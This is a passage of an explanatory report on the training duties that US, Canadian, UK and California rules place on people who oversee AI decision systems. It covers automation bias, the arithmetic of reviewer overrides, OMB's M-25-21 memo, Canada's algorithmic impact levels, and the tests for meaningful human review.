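# Training requirements for people who oversee AI systems outside the European Union

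## What is human oversight of AI, and why would it need training?

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Where the law lets a hospital, bank or benefits office use AI for decisions that matter to people, it often requires a person who can check the output and reject it. Some rules also require that this person be trained to do so.

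Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation has to choose particular people, train them and give them a place in its structure. These overseers monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. An override is an overseer's decision to reject, change or stop what the AI has proposed or begun. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or milder. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, likewise reserves the word "effective" for involvement with "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". By either measure, an overseer can follow every procedure and still fail at the job.

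### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

Suppose an AI tool reads head scans and marks suspected bleeding. A radiologist looks at each scan and signs the report, and nothing reaches the ward without the signature. This is usually called having a human in the loop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the causal structure of such arrangements, counts a person as in the loop if the output cannot take effect without their endorsement, however routine that endorsement has become. By this definition, a radiologist can be in the loop without really looking at the scan.

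A human is "on the loop" when an AI system acts on its own and a person monitoring it can step in. A bank's fraud filter, for example, blocks thousands of card payments an hour while an analyst watches a dashboard. The filter's decisions stand unless the analyst releases a payment or switches off a rule, such as one that has started blocking payments at every petrol station in a city.

Review after a complaint starts even later. For example, a housing office's system refuses a claim, the claimant objects, and an official reopens the file. The official usually has more time than the radiologist or the analyst, and often has new evidence from the claimant. But the official sees a skewed sample of decisions, because people complain about refusals and hardly ever about money they should not have received. The refusal may also have harmed the claimant before the review begins.

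*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how forms of live oversight tend to fail. Approving every decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest method, and reviewers with too many decisions start approving them without proper scrutiny. Monitoring is faster but depends on vigilance, which fades. The paper also describes a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, and so notices harm to individuals late. One person may do several of these jobs. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who corrects a single report and also alerts the developers to a pattern of errors.

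Training for oversight therefore needs to teach different skills for different roles. The radiologist needs to judge a case, the analyst needs to notice that something has changed, and the housing official needs to form a fresh view of a decision their own office has already made.

### Automation bias, complacency and loss of skill

The best-known reason to doubt an untrained overseer is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system without checking other evidence, either by following its recommendation or by missing a problem it did not flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

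Automation bias takes two forms, which the psychologist Linda Skitka calls commission and omission errors in *Automation*, a report for NASA. A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice, either without checking it or despite contradictory information. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine didn't detect it. Skitka had students do a simulated flight task, some with an automated monitor and some without. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while those without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six.

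Complacency is a lapse of attention and differs from automation bias, though it can lead to the same omission error. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, describes it as occurring when several tasks compete for a person's attention and the person stops watching the automated one. A fraud analyst who is also answering the phone and has not looked at the dashboard for twenty minutes is complacent. A housing official who sees a payslip that contradicts the system's income figure, and uses the system's figure anyway, is showing automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not cure it, which suggests that experience on the job cannot be relied on to replace training.

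Deskilling is a loss of skill in which a person does a task worse without AI than they did before they began using it. The evidence most often cited comes from four Polish endoscopy centres and concerns adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, experienced doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the centres introduced an AI aid, and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The drop is large enough to be a concern, but the study compared two periods without randomising anyone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the objections that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and that the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, which does not fit well with a real loss of skill. The study included only nineteen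 doctors, so its result is only an early signal.

The distinction matters for training because the remedies differ. Learning to check an AI's output against other evidence might reduce automation bias, but it does little for an analyst who has too many screens to watch. A doctor who has become worse at spotting problems without AI needs practice with the AI switched off.

### How a reviewer can make things worse

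Automation bias produces missed errors, which are wrong AI outputs that the overseer lets stand. Suspicion can produce wrongful overrides, in which the overseer rejects a correct output, so simply being more suspicious is not enough.

A hypothetical AI system decides 1,000 yes/no cases and gets 50 wrong. A heavy-handed reviewer catches 30 of those errors but also overturns 95 of the 950 correct outputs, which makes them wrong. That leaves 20 missed errors and 95 new ones, or 115 in total, compared with 50 if no one had reviewed the AI's decisions. A selective reviewer who catches the same 30 errors but overturns only 10 correct outputs leaves 20 missed errors and 10 new ones, or 30 in total.

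To find the break-even point, let $h$ be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches and $f$ the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overturns. The errors left at the end are

$$50(1-h) + 950f.$$

This is below 50 only if $50h > 950f$, or $h/f > 19$. The reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one, which means that more than half of all overrides must be right. The heavy-handed reviewer was right in 30 of 125 overrides (24%), and the selective reviewer was right in 30 of 40 (75%).

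The required ratio rises as the AI improves. For an error rate $e$ it is $(1-e)/e$, so at 1% it is 99. At that error rate, the selective reviewer, with the same rates of catching and overturning, would catch 6 of 10 errors but overturn about 10 correct outputs, leaving about 14 errors compared with 10 from the AI alone. Below an error rate of about 1.7%, this reviewer would introduce more errors than they corrected.

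Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, explains why more suspicion is not the answer. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to overseers. The theory splits performance into two parts. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The criterion is how much evidence the reviewer wants before overriding. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people's work with AI, gives the formula

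$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(h) - \Phi^{-1}(f),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a distance along the normal bell curve. The heavy-handed reviewer has a $d'$ of about 1.5 and the selective one about 2.6. If training changes only the criterion, $d'$ stays put and the reviewer slides along a fixed trade-off. On the standard assumption that the evidence for wrong and correct outputs follows two bell curves of equal width, the results look like this:

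| | Errors caught (of 50) | Correct outputs overturned (of 950) | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Heavy-handed reviewer | 30 | 95 | 115 |
| Heavy-handed reviewer, made more suspicious | 40 | 232 | 242 |
| Heavy-handed reviewer, at the best possible criterion | 6 | 3 | 47 |
| Selective reviewer | 30 | 10 | 30 |

Training the heavy-handed reviewer only to distrust the AI could more than double the damage. Teaching restraint would lower the total to 47 at best, which would barely justify the reviewer's salary. To bring the total close to 30, the reviewer would have to get better at telling when the AI is wrong and when it is right.

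All this counts a missed error and a wrongful override as equally bad, and often they aren't. A missed brain bleed can kill, while a false alarm may cost a second look at the scan. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* builds these stakes into the point at which a reviewer should override:

$$\beta^* = \frac{\Pr(\text{correct})}{\Pr(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{V_{CR} + C_{FA}}{V_{H} + C_{M}}.$$

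Here $\beta^*$ is how many times likelier the evidence must be if the output is wrong than if it is correct to justify an override. $C_M$ and $C_{FA}$ are the costs of a missed error and a wrongful override, and $V_H$ and $V_{CR}$ are the values of catching an error and of leaving a correct output alone. With equal stakes, $\beta^*$ is 19 in the example. If only the costs count and a missed error costs ten times as much as a wrongful override, $\beta^*$ falls to 1.9, which justifies a good deal of suspicion. Even the heavy-handed reviewer is worth having once a missed error costs more than about 3.2 times as much as a wrongful override (95 divided by 30). The selective reviewer is still better whatever the cost ratio, because they caught just as many errors with fewer wrongful overrides.

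People often seem to reject more correct AI recommendations than wrong ones. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 judgments on tasks such as spotting skin cancer and deepfakes, with an AI that was right 77% of the time. When wrong advice clashed with a person's own answer, the person rightly kept that answer in 80% of cases. When correct advice clashed with it, the person switched only 34% of the time. Correct advice was more common, so on these averages people rejected about 14 correct recommendations and 10 wrong ones in every 100 cases. Many participants were laypeople recruited online, so professional overseers may do better or worse. The remedy tested was a change in procedure rather than training. A person and the AI judged separately, and a second person broke ties, which was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people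 the AI's advice.

In the framework of Gaube and colleagues, an overseer needs to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. Training can still plausibly help overseers notice and interpret information, but it cannot supply information that the interface hides or give them the time and authority to act.

### Whom a training rule binds

A requirement to train overseers can take several legal forms, and the form determines who must obey it. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It binds everyone it covers, including private companies, and courts enforce it. In most countries, a regulation is a set of rules that a minister or agency writes under a power granted by statute. It is equally binding on those it covers, but a court can strike it down if the minister or agency exceeded that power. In the EU, "regulation" instead means EU legislation that is "directly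 applicable in all Member States".

Binding government policy is an instruction from the centre of government that officials in its departments must follow. A private company does not have to follow it unless it sells to the government and the contract repeats the terms. A member of the public harmed by a breach may be unable to enforce the policy in court.

Guidance is a regulator's published view of what the law requires or of what good practice looks like. It isn't binding by itself, but firms tend to read it closely because the regulator that wrote it may also decide whom to investigate. A voluntary standard comes from a standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and binds only those who adopt it or promise in a contract to follow it. The law can give a standard extra weight. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that organisations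 that follow the Act's official standards, once published, will be presumed to comply with the matching duties.

For comparison, Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. It does not specify what the training must cover. Under the amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

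## What must the United States and Canadian governments teach staff who use AI?

Both governments' training rules are policies that bind their own officials but not private employers. The US rule covers AI that strongly influences important decisions, and leaves each agency to decide what to teach. Canada scores each system that helps officials make decisions about a person or business, and the requirements are stricter for systems with higher scores.

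### The US training clause

The US rule comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies. Section 4(b)(iv) of OMB's memo of 3 April 2025, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, known as M-25-21, says agencies must ensure "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight for operators of AI", so that operators can interpret the AI's output, act on it and manage the risks. It also says training should recur at intervals the agency chooses and be specific to the system and how staff use it.

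The first sentence uses "must" and the second uses "should", so system-specific training is, on paper, a recommendation. An agency that sent every operator on the same general course would depart from that recommendation and might also struggle to argue that the course was "sufficient" for interpreting the output of, for example, a tool that reads chest X-rays.

The memo sets no syllabus, minimum number of hours or pass mark. It does require "assessment", and since the clause's heading is about human training and assessment, the natural reading is that agencies must assess operators as well as teach them. A five-question quiz after a slideshow would count as an assessment, but only a test in which operators have to find errors planted among real cases would show whether they can catch a wrong output.

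The memo does not mention automation bias. OMB lists seven factors that can create or worsen risks from AI, including inaccurate outputs, discrimination and deliberate manipulation of the system, but not operators trusting wrong outputs. An agency could sensibly treat that as one of the "associated risks" that operators have to manage, but OMB does not tell it to.

The memo also doesn't define "operator". A radiologist in a federal hospital who reads scans that an AI tool has marked is surely one. It's less clear whether an official who reopens a refused benefit claim is. Agencies must give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate, and they may use an existing appeals process to do it. The reviewers in that process may never have used the AI system. If they don't count as operators, the memo includes no training specifically for them.

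Training can also go out of date. OMB defines a "significant modification" as an update, or a change in how an agency uses a system, that makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. Agencies must plan how to reassess the system after such a change. The memo sets no matching deadline for retraining operators, so an operator could spend months checking a system whose typical mistakes have changed since they were trained.

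All this is separate from general AI literacy. The memo makes the whole federal workforce responsible for learning the basics of using AI responsibly, and it refers agencies to annual training from OMB and the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing and property agency. Such a course may explain what a language model is, but it can't teach a claims officer which kinds of claim a particular model tends to get wrong.

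### Which US systems carry the duty

The training clause applies only to high-impact AI. OMB defines this as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, privacy, health and safety, critical infrastructure, or access to housing, credit, employment or critical government services.

The memo also lists fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact when AI is a principal basis for the agency's actions. These include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who apply to enter the country, deciding on benefits, detecting benefit fraud and screening job applicants. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories doesn't meet the definition of high-impact can say so in writing to the agency's Chief AI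 Officer, the senior official in charge of its AI policy. The Chief AI Officer can reverse that conclusion at any time.

OMB says explicitly that an AI use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The phrase "principal basis" in the definition is harder to apply. Suppose a benefits officer receives an AI summary of each applicant's file and then decides the claim. The agency might argue that the summary is only a convenience and that the officer's judgment is the basis for the decision. That seems right if the officer reads the whole file. But if the officer has four minutes per claim and reads only the summary, the AI's output is the main basis for the decision, regardless of the agency's written procedures.

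So whether staff get the training can depend on how their agency thinks they behave. An agency that assumes its officers are checking carefully may conclude that the AI is not a principal basis and that the clause doesn't apply. It would then have no duty to address those officers' automation bias. The best solution is for the agency to look at what officers actually read before it classifies the system.

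The memo's definition of AI also narrows the duty. It excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, but includes even very simple systems that otherwise qualify. A small statistical model that ranks applicants therefore counts as AI, while a scoring sheet with weights that a committee chose does not, even if officials follow both without question.

### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

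A pilot programme is exempt from the minimum practices, including training, if it meets four conditions. It must be limited in scale and duration. The Chief AI Officer must certify it, and the agency must track that certification centrally. The agency must let people who may interact with the AI opt in and out when possible, with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must still apply the minimum practices "where practicable".

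A reasonable argument for this exemption is that an agency can hardly write a good course on a system's errors before it has seen the system at work, and a pilot is an inexpensive way to learn about them. But the exemption also covers the period when operators know the system least, and pilots involve real people's cases. It would make more sense to let agencies run a pilot with a rough course than with none, and the "where practicable" condition arguably requires that. The memo sets no maximum number of cases or months for a limited pilot.

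A Chief AI Officer may waive one or more of the minimum practices for a specific system after a written risk assessment. The assessment must conclude that meeting the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. After a hurricane, for instance, an emergency agency might waive training for staff who use a damage-mapping tool because a week of courses would delay aid. The Chief AI Officer can't delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must confirm each year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary where law and policy allow.

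The memo does not cover national security systems. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the minimum practices for their other systems, though OMB encourages them to comply. Separate policies, including the directive on autonomous weapons, govern military AI.

For everything else, agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the minimum practices in place. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI function. This is a stronger sanction than most training rules have, since it takes the tool away rather than fining someone. But it is hard to trigger over poor training. An agency with no training at all for a high-impact system is plainly in breach, but because each agency decides for itself what "sufficient" means, one with a bad course can say that it has complied. A person harmed by an untrained operator can't use the memo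 to sue, because it creates no rights for the public.

### What changed from the 2024 memo

M-25-21 replaced OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024), which the Biden administration had issued just over a year earlier. The new memo keeps much of the old structure. The differences that matter to overseers are mostly in the clauses surrounding the training requirement, which determine which systems the requirement covers and how much an agency learns about its own staff's mistakes.

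| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| AI subject to minimum practices | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI |
| Who can decide that a use on the presumed list doesn't qualify | Only the Chief AI Officer, after a documented risk assessment | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing |
| Pilots on real cases | No general exemption | Exempt if they meet four conditions |
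| Human review of a system in use | At least once a year and after significant modifications | Periodic, where feasible |
| Failures that arise from the people using the AI | Agencies should assess them | Not mentioned in the impact assessment |
| Other risks particular to the use | Agencies must identify them | OMB encourages agencies to identify them |
| AI that doesn't meet the minimum practices | Agencies must stop using it | Agencies must safely stop using it |

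For training, the most important advice dropped in 2025 was probably about failures. In 2024 OMB advised agencies to consider, as part of the impact assessment, how the AI and the wider system might fail, both on their own and "as a result of human users". An agency that followed this advice would have had to ask what happens when a tired officer accepts a wrong recommendation, and a good course needs to start from the answer. The 2025 assessment covers the system's purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights, but not how users might go wrong.

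The 2024 memo was also stricter about evidence from real use. Agencies had to retest the AI each year in conditions like those in which staff used it, and OMB wanted initial testing to consider feedback from human operators and reviewers. Under the 2025 memo, agencies still have to test before deployment and monitor afterwards, and they must offer users a way to give feedback where appropriate. But the 2025 memo's wording, such as "periodic" and "where feasible", gives agencies far more discretion than the 2024 memo's "at least annually".

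Merging two categories into one changed little by itself, because the test in both the 2024 and 2025 memos is whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision. Both memos allow waivers on the same two grounds, and both exclude national security systems. The 2024 memo also let an agency ask OMB for up to an extra year to bring a particular system into compliance, which the 2025 memo does not.

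Agencies were supposed to meet the minimum practices in the 2024 memo by 1 December 2024. Four months later, OMB replaced the memo, rescinded those practices and gave agencies another year to document the new ones.

### Canada's wider net

Canada's rule comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that sets management policy for the federal government, and the secretariat is its supporting department. The directive took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had to comply from April 2020. It now applies to about 97 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, because the agency's founding statute excludes it.

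The directive covers systems that make or support an administrative decision, which is an official decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It applies even if the system plays only a small part and an officer makes the final decision. The Government of Canada lists "a summary of relevant client information for officers" as an example of what is in scope, so the benefits officer's AI summary is covered. Under the US memo, the summary's status depends on how much weight it carries.

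The technology also matters less in Canada. The US definition of AI excludes a committee's scoring sheet, but Canada's rules cover a rules-based system if it replaces or assists human judgment. They don't cover a program that only applies an age limit set by regulation, because applying the limit never required judgment.

The two governments' rules differ most clearly on pilot projects. Canada's directive applies to even a small trial as soon as its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients, and exempts only research and testing that affect no one. A US agency could run a six-month trial of a claims tool without meeting the full training requirement, while a Canadian department would first have to assess the same tool and provide any training its level required.

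In the US, an agency's Chief AI Officer can grant a waiver within the agency and then report it. A Canadian department that wants an exception must get approval from the responsible assistant deputy minister and the department's chief information officer, and the request then goes to a government-wide review board. Both countries exclude national security systems, but the Government of Canada advises departments that use them for administrative decisions to follow every requirement that would not harm national security.

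### How a score becomes a training duty

Because the directive covers so much, departments must complete a questionnaire that separates trivial systems from dangerous ones. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the May 2026 version, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77.

Let $R$ be the risk score and $M$ the mitigation score. The final score $S$ is

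$$S = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } M < 0.8 \times 77 \\ 0.85R & \text{if } M \geq 0.8 \times 77 \end{cases}$$

A department that earns at least 62 mitigation points takes 15% off its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, then determines which of four impact levels applies, from Level I (little to no impact) to Level IV (very high impact).

The table below shows the training that the 2023 text of the directive, in force until June 2025, required at each level. The last column shows draft changes that the government proposed in November 2024.

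| Level | Score | Training in the 2023 text | Training in the November 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | Role-based training in using and explaining the system, at a high level |
| II | 26–50% | Documentation on the system's design and functionality | Same as Level I |
| III | 51–75% | Documentation, plus courses that staff must complete | Role-based training that includes technical aspects; recurring |
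| IV | 76–100% | Documentation, plus recurring courses and a means to verify completion | Same as Level III |

The 2023 text required departments to train employees well enough "to be able to review, explain and oversee" the system's operations, but only as the table prescribed. At Level II that meant giving them documentation, which isn't training in the ordinary sense. Even at Level IV, the department had to verify only that staff had finished the course, which doesn't establish whether they would notice a wrong output.

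It was sensible to make courses compulsory from Level III, because that is where a human had to make the final decision. At Levels I and II, a system could decide without direct human involvement. But many officers oversee Level II systems even though the directive doesn't require them to, and under the 2023 table they got only reading material.

The 15% discount can move a system across that line. A hypothetical system with 95 risk points, or 56% of the maximum, would be at Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score would fall to 80.75, or 48%, and it would drop to Level II. Under the 2023 table, the department could then replace compulsory courses with documentation. Mitigation points come from measures such as consultation, data quality, privacy and procedural fairness. Some of these may well make the system safer, but good privacy safeguards don't help an officer spot a bad recommendation.

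Another weakness in the scoring is that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. On a risk question, an unknown risk therefore gets the same score as a low one. A department that understands little about a system it bought could end up at a lower level, with less training for its staff, than one that investigated properly. Departments have to complete the questionnaire again before the system goes live, which should catch some of these gaps, but the same rule applies then.

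Questions about data account for up to 55 of the 169 points, and questions about impact for up to 52. Questions about the algorithm, including whether it can explain its outputs, account for at most 15. A system whose errors are unusually hard to detect needs well-trained overseers, but that difficulty can raise its level only a little.

### One assessment, taken through the levels

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* rate a machine-learning workload tool, apparently one for employment insurance, at Level I, the lowest level. The tool's listed capabilities include analysing large data sets to categorise, process and triage material. It scored 30 points for risk and 29 for mitigation. The mitigation score was too low to earn a discount on the risk score, so the final score, which determines the level, was also 30.

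The 2023 table required no training at Level I. The department also didn't need a peer review, a notice to clients or direct human involvement in decisions. Thirty points is about 18% on the 2026 scale, so the tool would still be at Level I.

Now suppose the department added functions that raised the score. At 60 points (36%), the tool would reach Level II, and the department would have to give staff documentation. At 110 points (65%), it would reach Level III. Staff would have to complete courses, a human would have to make each final decision, and the department head would have to approve the system. At 135 points (80%), staff would have to repeat the courses periodically, the department would need a way to verify that they had completed them, and the Treasury Board, rather than the department head, would have to approve the system.

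Some training would be useful even for the tool at 30 points, although none is required, because sorting errors are easy to miss. If the tool keeps sending one kind of claim to the back of the queue, each officer sees only a normal-looking pile of files and won't think to look for the problem without knowing it can happen. Half an hour of training would be enough to explain this. A course for every officer may not be worth the money if the tool only sorts files into queues and officers still decide every claim from the full record, since an error would then mostly cause delays. The US memo would probably not require training here either, because a tool that only orders the queue is unlikely to count as a principal basis for deciding a claim.

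Canada's passport system raises the same issue with higher stakes. According to the Government of Canada's *How automation technology and facial recognition is used to process Canadian passports*, an assessment found that the automated review tool has "little to no impact on Canadians", which is the definition of Level I. Officers still review all first-time, children's and complex applications, and only an officer can refuse a passport. This protects applicants from wrongful refusal by a machine, but it does less to catch complex applications that the tool fails to flag, because they may not reach an officer who would notice.

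### The 2024 draft and the 2025 amendments

Draft changes from the government's fourth review of the directive would have closed the training gap at the lowest impact level. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed training for each employee who develops, uses, manages or makes decisions relating to an automated system. Even the workload tool's users would have learned, in general terms, how to use it appropriately and explain what it does.

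The draft would have made the training "role-based", so that an officer who reviews decisions and a technician who maintains the software could learn different things. This is better than a single course for everyone because the skills differ so much. From Level III upwards, the training would have been recurring and would have covered technical aspects such as machine learning. The 2023 text required recurring courses only at Level IV. The draft also stated, at every level, that humans could override the system's decisions, and would have required departments to document those overrides.

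But the proposed training row no longer mentioned documentation, completed courses or a means to verify completion. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* instead recommended that the assistant deputy minister responsible for a system sign a report confirming that the system as a whole complied with the directive. Requiring a senior official's signature may well make departments take compliance more seriously than recording course completions would. But departments would have submitted the report before the system went live, so the signature couldn't show whether anyone attended the refresher course two years later.

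The consultation on these proposals ran until 8 January 2025, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists the main changes as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, better testing and monitoring, and more consistency with other policies. It doesn't mention training.

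The adopted text also differs from the draft. Subsection 6.3.8 was the duty to train employees in the draft, but in the directive that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat cites in its 2026 guidance, it covers Gender-based Analysis Plus, an assessment of how a system affects different groups of people. The duty to consult lawyers has moved from 6.3.10 to 6.3.12. It is unclear from the renumbering whether the government adopted the role-based version of the training row, kept the 2023 requirements or combined them. A department can confirm its current training duty only by checking the table of impact-level requirements in the directive now in force.

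## When does human review count only if the reviewer is trained?

Privacy law in the UK and California imposes extra duties on private employers, banks and landlords when a machine alone makes a decision. A decision that a person signed can still fall into that category if the person didn't know enough to review it. The law doesn't require companies to train anyone, but a company that wants to avoid the extra duties has a reason to train its reviewers.

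*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, distinguishes two roles of human review in UK law. Human review helps determine whether a decision is automated, and data protection law may also require it in its own right. LOTI wants reviewers to be competent in either case, but a lack of training has its largest legal effect when the review comes before the decision, because it can mean that no human review took place.

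### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK GDPR, the UK's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, covers public bodies and private companies. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced its rules on automated decisions with new Articles 22A to 22D, fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, even if a person signed it. The rules apply only if the decision is also significant, meaning that it has a legal or similarly serious effect on the person it concerns.

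The Act does not define "meaningful" or mention training. But it requires anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

If a significant decision is solely automated, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22B adds stricter limits for special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

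Training enters through the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the privacy regulator. In its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator lists five criteria for meaningful involvement. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
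- have enough training and the right qualifications to understand the system's "logic, outputs, limitations, and risks";
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The training criterion refers to "the system", so a general course on AI would probably not satisfy it. It also describes what the reviewer should understand, and a certificate of attendance is weak evidence of that. The ICO sets no hours, syllabus or test. In one of its examples, an HR manager reviews clocking-in data and then warns an employee about lateness. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement without mentioning training, presumably because a list of late arrivals is easy to understand. How much training a reviewer needs seems to depend on how hard the output is to interpret.

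The ICO expects reviewers to apply the criteria to every decision about a person. If an expert spot-checks one case in twenty, the other nineteen remain automated, however good the expert is. In another ICO example, a bank's algorithm sets a customer's credit limit and a human looks at the case only if the customer challenges it. That decision is solely automated because the review comes after it. The same applies when the housing official reopens a refused claim, so training that official cannot change the legal status of the original refusal.

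All five criteria come from a draft, and even final guidance would not be binding in the way the Act is. The ICO (2026) took comments on the draft until 29 May. Its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming, so the March wording is the best available statement of the ICO's view. A statutory code of practice should follow. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026), regulations in force from 12 May 2026 oblige the ICO to prepare one, and the firm expected it later in the year. The trade journal Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) still carried an article on what to expect from the code.

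Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, make regulations describing cases that do or do not have meaningful human involvement. These regulations could make the training criterion legally binding, or they could allow some kinds of review to count regardless of what the reviewer knows.

The Act already contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if no human has an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the result. A decision therefore falls outside that definition if an officer could have intervened, even one who had no idea what the output meant. The police rules are closer to the ordinary test, though they cover only decisions with adverse effects. A police force may withhold the usual safeguards on grounds such as protecting an investigation, if it reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably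 practicable with meaningful human involvement. The suspect may not know there was a decision to contest, so the competence of the person reconsidering it is unusually important.

### What a California reviewer must know

The California Privacy Protection Agency's (CPPA's) binding *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) contain its test for when human review counts. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT). The regulations do not apply to government bodies or to many non-profits.

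A tool is ADMT if it processes personal information and replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it. The second of these means that the business uses the tool's output to make a decision without human involvement. For there to be human involvement, the reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
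- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The test does not mention training. A recruiter could pass after working out the scoring system alone, or fail despite attending a two-day course. In principle this is better than a training rule, because it directly requires the knowledge that training should produce. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, nevertheless tells companies that they must ensure reviewers are trained to interpret and use the output. This is sensible, since a company may have to prove what a recruiter knew at a particular time. A record of completed training would help a little, but evidence that the recruiter had correctly explained a set of sample scores would be more convincing.

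The definition leaves unclear how much the reviewer must know. It could be enough to know that a score below 60 means "reject", or the reviewer might need to know what the score measures and when it tends to be wrong. The wording supports the more demanding reading, because someone who knows only the cut-off can follow the output but can hardly analyse it. The CPPA did not settle the question in its *Final Statement of Reasons Appendix B*, where it replied to commenters that the definition already had criteria for human involvement and needed no further clarification for now.

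The test is important largely because of a late change to the rules. The proposed rules also covered technology that substantially *facilitated* a human decision, so a tool could have been ADMT even if a capable person made the final choice. According to CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), the agency narrowed the definition to focus on a higher-risk use and to simplify compliance. The change left far more tools outside the rules. It also gave businesses a stronger reason to have a knowledgeable reviewer, because having one now takes the tool out of the definition.

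The agency weakened another incentive for training at the same time. A business must assess the risks before it uses ADMT for a significant decision, and the proposed rules would have required it to identify certain policies, procedures and training in that assessment. The final rules list training only as an example of a safeguard the business may consider, and even then the stated aim is to make the technology work and prevent unlawful discrimination. The agency also deleted language about evaluating whether human involvement was needed.

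### Laws that forbid unreviewed use

In New York, Washington State and Abu Dhabi, an organisation can't always respond to a failed review by accepting a few more duties.

New York's original LOADinG Act (the "legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act") prohibited state agencies from using automated decision-making systems without meaningful human review, according to Biometric Update's *New York governor signs legislation addressing AI, consumer data protection*. An agency whose reviewers didn't qualify would therefore break the law by using the system.

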